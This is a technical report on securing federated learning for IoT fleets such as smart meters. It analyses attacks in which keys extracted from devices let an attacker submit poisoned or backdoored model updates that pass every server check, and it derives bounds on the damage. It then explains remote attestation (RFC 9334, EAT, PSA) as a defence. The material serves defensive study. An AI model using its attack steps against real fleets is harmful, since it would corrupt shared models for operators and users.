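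The argument assumes that the attacker can read everything the start-up code can read, and that nothing from outside the device enters the calculation. Protective hardware removes the first assumption. Skartsilas (2025), in *Asymmetric Attestation Protocol for Constrained IoT Devices*, credits England and colleagues with showing that this takes little hardware, just enough to keep a secret that only the start-up code in read-only memory can access. DICE builds on that result. Software alone cannot enforce this restriction, because an attacker with full control can undo whatever the firmware set up.

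Software designs can avoid only the second premise, by relying on something outside the device. One option is to fetch the key from a server after each restart. But the server has to verify that the request comes from the real meter, so the meter needs a login key that survives the power cut, and the same argument applies to that key. The operator does gain some control, since the server can refuse a meter reported stolen. If the server is reachable only from inside the building, a thief who carries the meter away cannot fetch the key.

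A secret that a person types in is an exception to the argument, because the device does not hold it while switched off. This suits a laptop better than a fleet of meters, because someone would have to visit every meter after a power cut. Short codes are also weak once an attacker has copied the encrypted key. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and at a tenth of a second per guess, a computer could try them all in under 17 minutes.

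Replacing the key often can limit how long a stolen copy is useful, though it doesn't prevent copying. If the meter gets a new key every day, a stolen key is useful for at most a day unless the thief can also get the next one. The meter usually authenticates its request for a new key with the old key or with a long-term key in storage, and a thief who has copied that key can do the same.

Replacing keys can at least expose a theft. If the server accepts each old key for only one replacement, and both the meter and the thief try to replace the same key, the server rejects the second request. The operator can then infer that two parties may hold the key. An attacker who still controls the meter can avoid this by copying each new key as it arrives.

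None of these measures protects K while the device is running, because the key, or something equivalent to it, is in working memory, where software with full control of the device can copy it. Fetched keys and typed secrets mainly help when a device is stolen while switched off.

### A framework for ESP32 clients

*Secure Federated Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices Using Lightweight Cryptography* (Tursynbek, Albanbay and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated learning design for microcontrollers that combines frequent key replacement with a stored long-term key. Three ESP32-S3 boards served as clients and a Raspberry Pi 4 as the server. The boards trained a small neural network to sort network traffic into 16 classes, including normal traffic and various attacks.

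In each round, the client encrypts its update and adds a message authentication code made with HMAC-SHA256, a standard hash-based method. The code covers the client's identifier, the round number, a fresh random value and the encrypted update. The server checks the code and the round number before it decrypts anything.

The team compared three ciphers designed for small devices. The table gives each cipher's measured encryption time and working memory. It also gives the calculated time to encrypt a 40,000-byte update, which is about the size of one from the team's network if each weight takes four bytes. The energy figures are also calculated.

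| Cipher | Time per byte | Time per 40,000-byte update | Working memory | Energy per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECK | 0.135 µs | 5 ms | 504 bytes | 0.014 µJ |
| SIMON | 0.407 µs | 16 ms | 568 bytes | 0.046 µJ |
| PRESENT | 89.4 µs | 3.6 s | 656 bytes | 11 µJ |

Energy figures from Tursynbek and colleagues imply that PRESENT used roughly 800 times as much energy per byte as SPECK. The reported totals cannot be compared directly because they correspond to test runs of different lengths: 138 mJ for 10 million bytes with SPECK, 185 mJ for 4 million with SIMON and 446 mJ for 40,000 with PRESENT. PRESENT works on small groups of bits and rearranges individual bits, which takes many instructions on a 32-bit processor, while SPECK uses additions and rotations that the processor performs directly.

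After 20 rounds, the shared model reached 85.43% accuracy, compared with 86.80% for a model trained on all the data in one place. Encryption cannot have caused that gap, because the server recovers exactly the numbers that the client sent. The test was also easy, with 4,000 training examples split evenly among three clients that had similar data.

With SPECK, then, encrypting an update costs a board very little. The weakness is in the stored key. Client and server agree on new session keys through an exchange that an eavesdropper cannot reproduce, and the team recommends repeating it after a restart, a timeout or a set number of rounds. To prove its identity during the exchange, the client uses a long-term key:

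device key = HMAC(master key, device identifier)

Each client does this calculation itself, so each needs the master key. Since device identifiers are not secret, anyone who copied the master key from one client could calculate the device key of every client in the fleet. The factory could avoid this by calculating the device keys itself and installing only the matching key on each board, so that a theft from one board would expose only one client.

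When a client replaces its session keys, someone who later copies its long-term key still cannot decrypt sessions recorded earlier. But that person can start a new session in the client's name, however often the real client replaces its session keys.

Tursynbek and colleagues assume that each client stores its keys securely, and they do not test this assumption. Their attacker can read and change network traffic but has no physical access to a board. They also exclude poisoning by malicious clients. Their threat model therefore omits an attacker who compromises a client through software, which requires no physical access. They acknowledge that their message authentication codes cannot stop a legitimate client from misbehaving, and suggest digital signatures or robust aggregation as future work. Signatures would still require each client to store a private key securely.

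### Copying a key or borrowing it

Suppose malware controls meter 17 for one day, until the manufacturer's patch removes it. If the key is in flash, the malware can copy it. The attacker can then sign updates as meter 17 from another computer, even after the meter is patched or unplugged, until the server stops accepting the key.

If a secure element holds the key instead, the attacker can only misuse it. Until the patch removes the malware, it can send the element the hash of a false update and get back a valid signature. During its day on the meter, the malware could also collect signatures on messages for later rounds. To prevent this, the server can send an unpredictable number at the start of each round and require it in the signed message.

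A fresh number proves only that the signature is recent. To prevent misuse, the protected part of the device must also refuse to sign an update without evidence that the approved training program produced it from the weights the server sent for that round and readings that the ordinary software could not change. A secure element that receives only a hash cannot check any of this. The meter prototype by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes comes closer to meeting these conditions because it keeps the sensor readings and the training under the same protection as the key.

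## What can an attacker do with an extracted client key?

An attacker who has copied meter 17's private key can connect to the federated learning server from an ordinary computer, sign in as client 17 and wait for the server to pick that client for a round.

### Why every check passes

The server checks this client as it would any other:

1. It decrypts the update. The attacker opened the connection with client 17's key, so both ends hold the same session keys and decryption works normally.
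2. It looks up client 17 in its register and finds a valid entry, since nobody has reported a theft.
3. It checks the signature against client 17's public key. The attacker signed with the matching private key, so the signature is correct.
4. It looks for the current round number and the random number it sent out when the round began. The attacker received both and signed them together with the update.

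These checks still work as designed, but they assume that only meter 17 has the key, which is no longer true. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) states that "channel security cannot stop malicious authenticated clients." A stronger cipher or signature would not help. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) proposes cryptography meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, but states that someone who extracts a device's keys could still submit malicious updates "with full cryptographic validity".

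The operator may detect the theft if the real meter is still running. If the meter and the attacker both answer the same request, the server receives two different updates from client 17, both correctly signed. The operator then knows that something is wrong but can't tell from the signatures which update is real. If the meter is offline or retired, there is no conflict to notice.

### An update without a meter

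An attacker who has copied the key no longer needs the meter to submit an update. The update need not use any of the household's readings or result from training at all.

This matters because training restricts what an update can contain. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. If x is larger, a small increase in x raises the result by the same amount, while a small increase in y changes nothing. The gradient with respect to either input is therefore always 1 or 0. False data can never produce a gradient of 7, but someone who writes the update directly can enter 7 or any other number. Neural networks contain many such functions.

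An attacker who fully controls the meter can change its update as freely as one with a copied key, but loses that control when someone patches or unplugs the meter. With a copied key, the attacker can work on a separate computer, where monitoring software on the meter can't detect the activity. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some poisoning attacks need extra computation, which slows a compromised client down. This is less of an obstacle on a computer with a faster processor than the meter's.

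An attacker with client 17's key can take part only in rounds for which the server picks client 17, and the key does not affect that choice. If the server picks 100 of 10,000 clients at random, client 17 takes part in about one round in 100. In those rounds the attacker also receives the current shared model, as every participant does. The key does not reveal other clients' updates. Some published attacks require access to those updates, which Chen and colleagues consider an unrealistic assumption.

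### How far can stolen identities move the model?

If the server caps the size of each client's change, the averaging rule firmly limits what an attacker can do with stolen identities. Client i's change is Δ_i = O_i − W, and its size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a change is larger than the cap C, the server scales it down to size C without changing its direction. With C = 1, for example, the server would divide a change of size 50 by 50.

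Suppose that k of the m updates in a round come from stolen identities. Together they add this to the model:

(η / m) · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k)

A sum of k changes is largest when they all point the same way, and then its size is at most kC. The stolen identities can therefore shift the average by at most

kηC / m

With m = 100 clients, k = 5 stolen identities, a server rate of η = 1 and a cap of C = 1, the limit is 5 × 1 × 1 / 100 = 0.05.

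This figure is relative to a round in which the five clients sent no change. If the real meters would have sent changes of size 1 in the opposite direction, the model can end up 0.10 from where it should have been. The 95 honest clients could move it by up to 0.95 if their changes all pointed the same way, but honest changes partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can make all five malicious changes point in the same direction.

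Without a cap on the size of a change, an attacker with even one stolen identity can have any effect on the average. Dividing by m still shrinks every change by a factor of 100, but the attacker can send a change large enough to make up for it. Adding honest clients does not fix this, because the attacker can scale the change up to match the larger m.

A server that weights clients by their number of training examples needs a second cap, on the number of examples it credits to each client, because it cannot count the examples itself. If 95 honest clients report 20 examples each and five stolen identities report 1,000 each, the five account for 5,000 of the 6,900 reported examples, or 72% of the weight, and the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.72. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting each client's dataset in this way was a very effective defence against data poisoning.

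The limit of 0.05 applies to one round. The shifts from using five stolen identities in each of 20 rounds could add up to 1.0 if nothing pulled the model back. Honest clients usually pull it back, because they start each round from the shifted model and train away its errors, but they can correct only the errors that show up in their own data.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) measured how a cap on the size of client updates affects backdoors. Without a cap, one malicious client that took part in a single round could plant a backdoor in the shared model, in tests with 30 and 40 participants. A cap stopped this. A suitably tight cap also stopped a client that took part in every round, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, as long as the backdoor concerned common inputs. Caps were of limited use against backdoors that concerned rare inputs, such as European-style handwritten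 sevens, which few honest clients had in their data. A cap limits how far the weights move, but a small movement can be enough to change the answer on an input that few other clients train on.

The server normally has to see each update to cap its size, but secure aggregation hides individual updates. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the cap.

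### One flaw, many identities

The limit grows with k, so a great deal depends on how much work it takes to steal the next key:

- If each device has its own key and the attacker must open the case to get it, one attack yields one identity.
- If the devices have different keys but share a flaw that works over the network, the attacker can repeat the same attack on every device within reach.
- If every device stores the same master key, as in the ESP32 framework by Tursynbek and colleagues, one device yields the identities of the whole fleet.
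- If the attacker obtains the key with which the operator certifies new clients, there is no need to steal identities, because the attacker can create them.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes call fleets of identical devices "monocultures". Giving each device its own key protects a monoculture from the third case but not the second.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tries to prevent such attacks by admitting only clients whose identity an issuer has certified. Its threat model assumes that the issuer's signing key is safe. Even then, an attacker with stolen client keys can get around this kind of registration, because the stolen identities are already registered.

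Robust aggregation has the same weak point. Suppose the server picks 100 clients and uses a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values for each weight. This works as intended as long as no more than ten of the clients are hostile. If each client independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of more than ten hostile clients in a round is about one in 160 million.

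Now suppose that all the clients run the same firmware, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw in it and uses it on every device. Each client's risk is still 1%, but the chance of more than ten hostile clients is now also 1%. The trimmed mean tolerates as many hostile clients as before, but its safety depended on clients being compromised independently, which tends not to hold when they share firmware.

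With enough stolen identities, an attacker can make the robust rule favor malicious updates over honest ones. If 60 of the 100 updates come from stolen identities and agree with one another, the median for each weight falls among their values, and the 40 honest updates are the outliers.

### The case that poisoning is a minor risk

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued that such numbers of hostile clients are unrealistic. Earlier studies often assumed that attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a large botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and keep it hidden from Android's defences. Anyone able to do that could make money more directly through bank fraud or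 ransomware.

They put the realistic share at no more than 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They also assumed that the operator already keeps out Sybil attacks, and they studied only untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse in general. Backdoors were outside their tests. With plain averaging and no defence, they reported these accuracies:

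| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With a robust rule or a simple cap on update size, the loss was at most about one percentage point at these shares. In a 5,000-round test where 0.1% of clients used model poisoning, the loss was less than five points with the cap and zero with two robust rules.

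The main reason is that the server selects clients at random. The FEMNIST test had 34,000 clients, so 0.01% is three or four. If the server picks 50 clients per round, it picks one of those three or four about once in 200 rounds.

The results with a cap are more convincing than those with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They also wrote that, under plain averaging, a single model-poisoning client stops all further learning once the server picks it. A model could therefore do well for 200 rounds, collapse in the next and still get a good score. An operator would get that accuracy only by noticing the collapse and restoring an earlier version. The paper also reports inconsistent losses for FEMNIST. Its introduction gives the same losses as the table, two points for data poisoning and ten for model poisoning, but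 its results section gives about five and two.

### Do the phone numbers apply to meters?

The 0.01% estimate is based on how hard it is to break into phones one at a time and keep control of them. For a utility with a million meters, it would mean 100 compromised meters, which may be too high if the attacker has to open each case. But if 30% of the meters run a firmware version with a remotely exploitable flaw, the attacker could obtain 300,000 identities. If the meters share a master key, compromising one could be enough to obtain all million identities. An attacker with extracted keys also doesn't need to stay hidden on each device, which was part of the difficulty with phones.

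One of the replies came from the same research group. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish compromised clients, which are real devices under an attacker's control, from fake clients, which an attacker adds to the system. They accept that compromised clients will be rare, below 1%, in well-defended systems such as Gboard, but say fake clients could exceed 10% where registration is weak. They place traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers in between, because criminals already sell access to hijacked ones for as little as a dollar each.

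They tested CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and the median as the aggregation rule. In a similar test without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured 84.2% for the median. The results depended on how many clients were hostile and on whether the attacker had real data:

| Attacker's access | Share of hostile clients | Accuracy under attack | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake clients | 10% | 49.04% | $112 |
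| 100 compromised clients | 10% | 33.10% | $10,000 |
| 251 fake clients | 20% | 32.78% | $251 |
| 5 compromised and 244 fake clients | 20% | 11.49% | $500 |
| 200 compromised clients | 20% | 10.61% | $20,000 |

Random guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. The costs are rough because they depend on the one-dollar price and a guess that 1% of hijacked devices run the application. Even so, the results show that an attacker with data from a handful of real clients can do nearly as much damage as one who controls hundreds.

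An attacker with extracted keys fits neither category, because the identities are real and registered but may have no devices behind them. A register of approved clients keeps out fake clients but does not stop this attacker.

Random client selection also protects less as the number of stolen identities grows. If the attacker holds 0.01% of identities and the server picks 100 clients per round, about 99% of rounds have no hostile clients. If the attacker holds 5%, only about 0.6% of rounds have none.

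Lycklama and colleagues accept the findings on untargeted attacks but disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues about which attacks matter most. They argue that an operator will eventually notice a model that stops improving, but may not notice a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued that a loss of a few points of accuracy is hard to spot because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model could have been. Both can be right, since a small general loss and a backdoor are each hard to see in the overall accuracy figure.

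### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The newer studies have not settled how many clients an attacker could control. They mostly show how much the answer matters.

Chen and colleagues come closest to agreeing with the sceptics. They re-ran well-known attacks with unequal devices, unreliable connections, random client selection and 1% to 10% of clients hostile. Their simulations had 100 clients, ten per round, so 1% means a single client. Several attacks that had looked strong under ideal conditions lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy, and results varied widely between datasets. They excluded attackers who enlarge their updates because large updates are conspicuous. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it leaves out one who only wants to ruin the model.

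They also listed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 of which had no stated protection against poisoning. Most relied on simple averaging. The low losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues found with a cap therefore cannot be assumed for a system that runs one of these platforms unmodified.

By contrast, *XFED* (2026) found that its new attack generally did more damage as the share of hostile clients grew, and left the model nearly unusable at the higher shares. The tests covered shares from 1% to 30% and included a set-up with 10,000 clients, of which the server picked 1% per round. In the tests with a small, fixed group of clients, only one defence, FLTrust, worked at every share. FLTrust needs a small set of clean data on the server, which an operator may not have if it chose federated learning to avoid collecting data.

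Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues simulated up to 5,000 phones, sensors and gateways in *Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices*. They report that attacks succeeded 78.2% of the time on average and that no defence detected more than 31% of malicious updates. The study does little to settle the dispute, because 10% to 30% of its devices were malicious from the start. Its figures are also inconsistent. The average success rate against plain averaging is 87.9%, which is higher than the rate for any of the four types of attack (70.2% to 84.6%). Each robust rule also has exactly the same success rate against all four types, which is implausible for separate experiments.

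Defence studies have similar problems. In a benchmark also called *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 defences against 15 attacks because the inventors of a defence typically test it alone, against only a few attacks. In *A Systematic Review on the Practicality of Poisoning Defenses in Federated IoT Systems*, Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers favour hybrid defences, which combine several methods, and that many studies use weak threat models and unsuitable measures of success. Their research group, DIPPER Lab, says that many defences assume identical devices and perfect networks. Real sensors drop out and differ in speed, so a defence that worked in such a test may reject honest clients or miss hostile ones in the field. The review covers published studies rather than incidents, so it is evidence that the defences are poorly tested,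 but not of how often attacks happen.

No single percentage of compromised meters fits every fleet. If each meter has its own key, the server caps updates, and the attacker must open each case, the low estimates seem about right and general damage to the model should be small. If the meters share a master key or a remotely exploitable flaw, 10% or 30% is possible, and the studies that assume such shares become relevant.

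### Has it happened?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning a federated model with keys extracted from IoT devices. The parts of such an attack are well documented separately. SEC Consult and others found private keys in firmware, criminals rent out hijacked cameras and routers, and researchers have poisoned federated models in simulation. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* describes the full attack only as something an adversary "could" do.

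The lack of cases is some evidence that attackers have found easier ways to make money, as Shejwalkar and colleagues would expect. It is weak evidence about the danger to IoT fleets, partly because the production systems these papers name, such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, run mainly on phones. A successful attack might also be hard to detect. The server's log would show a registered client, a correct signature and a current round number. If the model's accuracy settled at 80% instead of 85%, the operator might conclude that 80% was the best the data allowed.

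## How does remote attestation work?

Remote attestation gives the server evidence about the client device as well as its key. If the server checked only the key, a copied key would pass. A protected part of meter 17 measures the meter's software and signs the result with an attestation key that the ordinary software cannot read.

### The roles in RFC 9334

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, an architecture that the IETF published in January 2023. It is not itself a standard, and it leaves message formats to other documents. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work among these roles:

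| Role | Task | In a fleet of meters |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The meter |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service that the utility or the meter's maker runs |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The federated learning server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and key | The chip or meter maker |
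| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds the firmware |

One organisation can take several roles. A utility might run the verifier and the federated learning server on the same machine, and a meter maker will often be both endorser and reference value provider. Keeping the verifier separate from the server helps when the fleet is mixed. If a utility buys meters from four makers, only the verifier has to process four kinds of evidence, and the server can read one kind of result.

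The verifier's owner sets the rules for which evidence is acceptable, and the server's owner sets the rules for what to do with the result. The server can do more than accept or reject a client. For example, it could accept a meter whose firmware is one version behind but put a tighter cap on the size of its model update.

A device cannot produce evidence about its own root of trust, so the verifier needs an endorser, the device's maker, to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that if the device uses a TPM, the verifier also relies on the code that sends measurements to the TPM.

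### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the server has picked meter 17 for a round.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The server sends the nonce to the meter along with the model weights.
2. The isolated part of the meter, such as the Secure World of a TrustZone-M chip, hashes the meter's code to produce the measurement.
3. The isolated part signs the measurement together with the nonce, and the meter sends back the measurement and the signature.
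4. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the measurement among its reference values.
5. The server receives the verifier's result and decides whether to accept the client.

The signature in step 3 is

σ = Sign(sk, H(measurement, nonce))

Here sk is the private attestation key and H is a hash function. The verifier cannot recover the measurement from a hash, so the meter must send it separately. The verifier hashes that measurement with the nonce it issued and uses the matching public key to check σ against the result.

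If malware has altered the code, the measurement no longer matches the reference value. The malware can send the old measurement, but it cannot produce a valid σ for it without sk. It also cannot reuse an earlier σ, because that signature covers an earlier nonce. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) requires at least 64 bits of randomness in a nonce. If an attacker had recorded a million old answers, the chance that a new 64-bit nonce matched one of them would be about one in 18 trillion.

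Designs differ in when they measure the device. In the RISC-V prototype by Shepherd and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the device's memory each time a request arrives. Producing a report took one board about 5 seconds for 64 KB of memory and about 15 seconds for 256 KB. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the bootloader measures each piece of software as it loads and stores the results in secure memory. When a request arrives, an attestation service in the isolated part only has to read and sign the stored values. The device responds faster, but its measurements date from its last restart.

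### Why the update belongs inside the hash

The signature above does not cover the update. An attacker could copy client 17's update-signing key from flash even if the attestation key is safe in protected hardware. The real meter would still run approved firmware and answer a challenge correctly. If the server checks only that it received a valid report and a correctly signed update in the same round, it may accept the meter's report alongside the attacker's false update.

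Both token specifications contain warnings about versions of this problem. Lundblade and colleagues discuss devices with several parts, each of which can make a report. If a part's report is merely sent alongside the main one, an attacker can replace it with a good report from another device. Tschofenig and colleagues forbid a device from giving evidence to an untrusted challenger, because the challenger could use it to pose as the device.

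The remedy is to hash the update O_i with everything else:

σ = Sign(sk, H(measurement, nonce, O_i))

The verifier now needs the update, or a hash of it, to check σ. If anyone has replaced O_i along the way, the check fails. To replace it undetected, an attacker with a copied client key would also need the attestation key or control of the meter.

Shepherd and colleagues instead bind the report to a connection. Each device signs a hash that covers its report, both sides' nonces and the public values used to calculate their shared encryption key. The encrypted connection therefore has to end at the device that made the report, and anything that arrives over it comes from that device, provided the device keeps the session key secret.

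Binding shows which device an update came from, but not how the device computed it, so it does not prevent key misuse. Arm's token helps a little by including a number whose sign shows the verifier whether the signature request came from the Non-Secure World (negative) or the Secure World (positive). Evidence about the training run itself requires a proof of execution.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

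A nonce is one of three ways to show that evidence is recent:

| Method | What the device needs | What the verifier needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A message from the verifier before it can answer | A record of every open nonce | An extra exchange of messages |
| Timestamp | A trustworthy, synchronised clock | A clock | Many isolated areas have no clock of their own |
| Epoch identifier | The latest identifier | The last few identifiers | Someone who delays identifiers can pass off old evidence as new |

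With timestamps, the device signs the current time together with the measurement, and the verifier rejects evidence older than some limit. The verifier doesn't have to send a challenge first. But if the device's only clock is outside the isolated part, malware may be able to change it, and the signed time is then weak evidence that the measurement is recent.

An epoch identifier is a value that a distributor sends to every device and the verifier at regular intervals. Each device includes the latest one it has received in its evidence. Many devices can use the same identifier, so the verifier avoids the growth in records that nonces cause as devices are added. The verifier has to accept a few recent identifiers because a new one does not reach every device at once. If identifiers change every minute and can take three minutes to arrive, the verifier has to keep about the last three.

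Birkholz and colleagues warn, however, that an attacker who can alter identifiers in the distribution channel could keep every participant in one epoch indefinitely. Authenticating the identifiers prevents this, but a compromised router could still delay new ones, which could lead a verifier to accept evidence that a device made before an attacker took it over.

For most federated learning clients, the nonce is the natural choice. It usually requires an extra exchange, but the server already has to send each selected client the model weights and can include the nonce in the same message.

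A fresh nonce does not date the measurement, which may be much older than the signature. Its age is

(time of appraisal − time the verifier sent the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

The verifier can use its own clock to limit how old the signature can be, but it has to trust the device for the age of the measurement. If a meter measured its firmware at start-up 40 days ago and answers a challenge in two seconds, the signature is at most two seconds old but the measurement is 40 days old. A verifier that checks only the nonce would not detect the measurement's age.

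### Passport or background check?

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for evidence to reach the verifier. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives a result, much as an employer asks a former employer about an applicant. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence directly to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to any relying party until the result expires, like a passport.

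A meter on mains power can easily handle a background check in every round. This gives the server a new result each round, but it can't admit any clients while the verifier is unreachable. The server also receives the raw evidence, which may include the exact firmware version, and an attacker who obtained the version could use it to identify vulnerable devices.

The passport model suits a device that is often asleep, because the device can attest once and then join several rounds. Suppose a battery-powered sensor joins a round every hour and needs 15 seconds to produce a report, like the RISC-V board with 256 KB. Attesting every time would keep its processor busy for six minutes a day, whereas a daily passport would take 15 seconds. However, the server would then rely on older information. If malware takes over the sensor an hour after the verifier issues a 24-hour passport, the server may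 keep accepting that passport for another 23 hours.

A passport also predates the updates it accompanies, so its signature cannot cover them. The verifier can solve this by including in the passport a public key whose private key is in the sensor's isolated part. In each round, the sensor uses the private key to sign its update and that round's nonce. The server then has a fresh signature on every update, although the evidence about the software is still as old as the passport.

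Some devices send data on their own schedule and rarely listen for messages. For them, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a list from April 2026, includes work on one-way attestation, in which no challenge comes first, and on a common format for epoch identifiers. A federated learning client gains less from this work than a simple sensor would, because it has to be awake to receive the weights before it can train and can receive a nonce at the same time.

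### Getting the attestation key onto the device

Before remote attestation can work, the device needs a private attestation key and the verifier must be able to recognise the matching public key. The factory can generate the key pair on its own equipment and copy the private key to the device. It can encrypt the private key in transit, but the device then needs a decryption key, which someone must already have installed securely. Encrypting that key as well would require yet another key on the device. According to Birkholz and colleagues, manufacturers commonly combine cryptography with physical security, which can range from a protected area inside a chip to a locked building.

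Alternatively, the device can generate the key pair itself and never release the private key. The public key is not secret, but the factory has to make sure that nobody swaps it on the way to the endorser. Otherwise the maker could vouch for a key that an attacker controls. If the chip has a sound source of randomness, generating the key pair on the device is safer because there is no other copy of the private key to steal.

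The verifier can store every device's public key or rely on certificates. With certificates, it needs only the maker's own key, and the maker doesn't have to report each new device. But Tschofenig and colleagues note that running a certificate authority is complex and may cost more than some makers can afford. A plain list for a million meters takes only about 97 MB, with a 33-byte identifier and a 64-byte public key per meter. Keeping the list correct as technicians install and replace meters is more work than storing it.

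A list also lets the server check that a meter belongs to the utility. A maker's certificate proves only that the meter is genuine, so someone who buys the same model can present equally good evidence. The server therefore needs a register of the utility's meters whichever method the maker uses.

Birkholz and colleagues set no minimum level of protection for a device's attestation key. At the high end, specialised hardware resists attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or pick up its electrical signals. A TEE gives moderate protection, since only security software can reach the key. At the low end, an operating system keeps the attestation program apart from other programs and restricts administrator rights. A very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, may have no operating system that can do this, and its only real isolation may be its "sturdy housing".

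A housing does not stop a software adversary, who could copy the key and sign whatever measurement the verifier expects. The verifier could not tell that signature from one made by a tamper-resistant chip, so it has to learn from the endorser how each device model protects its key.

### Token and reference-value formats

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed set of named values called claims. A simple token might contain the nonce, a serial number, a code for the manufacturer, and the name and version of the software. Other claims cover measurements, the time since the last restart, and whether the debug port is on. EAT became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in April 2025.

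Lundblade and colleagues include a profile, or fixed set of options, for constrained devices. The token must use CBOR, a compact binary encoding, and carry a single signature made with one of three standard algorithms. Every request needs a new nonce, so timestamps and epoch identifiers cannot replace it. The nonce is the only claim the profile requires, so a token could comply with the profile without containing any measurement. A federated learning operator would therefore have to define a stricter profile.

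Arm's PSA token is such a profile for chips that follow Arm's Platform Security Architecture. It appeared in June 2025 as an independent submission, and it is not an IETF standard. Trusted Firmware-M, the reference software for TrustZone-M, implements it. A compliant token has to include these items, among others:

- the nonce or epoch identifier
- an identifier for the individual device's attestation key and another for the design of its root of trust
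- the root of trust's lifecycle state, such as "secured" or "decommissioned"
- a hash of each piece of software that the root of trust loaded, with an identifier for whoever signed that software

The lifecycle state matters because a chip that is still on the production line, or whose root of trust is open for debugging, may correctly sign evidence that is worthless. Tschofenig and colleagues allow verifiers to trust a token only if the device is secured or if debugging is open solely outside the root of trust. The device identifier makes a meter traceable across reports, which anonymous attestation is meant to prevent.

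The verifier can require each item in the list of software to match a particular hash, which means adding a new entry for every firmware release, or it can accept anything signed by a known signer. The second policy is easier to run, but on its own it also accepts old releases with known flaws. Under either policy, the operator has to check that the training program is measured, because the standard measurements cover the early stages of start-up and anything the device loads later needs a custom extension.

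Verifiers also need reference values in a form they can read. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a format for them, CoRIM, which also carries endorsements. Several companies can help describe one device, ideally each covering the part it knows best. For instance, the chip maker might supply hashes for the Secure World's code, and the meter maker those for the application. A manifest can also set a minimum security version, so the verifier doesn't need a separate entry for every later release.

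*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM) is still a draft and could change. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in last call, the working group's final round of comments, and is intended to become a Proposed Standard. A review in January 2026 found issues with an earlier version. An operator who builds a verifier now can use a stable token format but should expect to revise the part that reads reference values.

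### What a valid report establishes

Suppose the verifier accepts a report from meter 17. Strictly, the signature proves that someone with the private attestation key signed this measurement together with this nonce, after the verifier had generated the nonce. To conclude that meter 17 had loaded approved code, the verifier has to assume the following:

- **Key:** The private key exists only in the isolated part of meter 17, and the verifier has the right public key for that meter.
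- **Root of trust:** The measuring code is genuine, nobody has tampered with the hardware, and the maker's description of it is true.
- **Measurement:** The measured memory includes the code that matters, and nothing changes that memory during the measurement. Shepherd and colleagues assume that nothing interrupts the measurement.
- **Reference values:** They are authentic and up to date, and the software they describe is acceptable.
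- **Cryptography:** The hash function and signature scheme are secure, and nobody could predict the nonce.
- **Verifier:** No attacker controls the verifier or its rules, and the server can recognise a genuine result.

If all of these hold, the measured memory contained approved code at the time of measurement. If the hash also covers the update, the isolated part of meter 17 signed exactly that update. Neither conclusion covers what happens to a program after the device measures it.

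A manufacturer can settle some of these assumptions once, when it designs the chip and sets up the factory, but the reference values must be kept up to date for as long as the fleet is in service. If a meter maker releases new firmware before the verifier has its hashes, a verifier that requires exact matches will reject every meter that has installed the update and accept those still running the old version.

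## What does a valid attestation report leave unproved?

A meter can send a correct signature over an approved measurement and still contribute a false model update. The measurement records which program was in memory at one moment, but not what that program did afterwards or whether the meter's readings were true. The signature is also trustworthy only if the attestation key has stayed secret.

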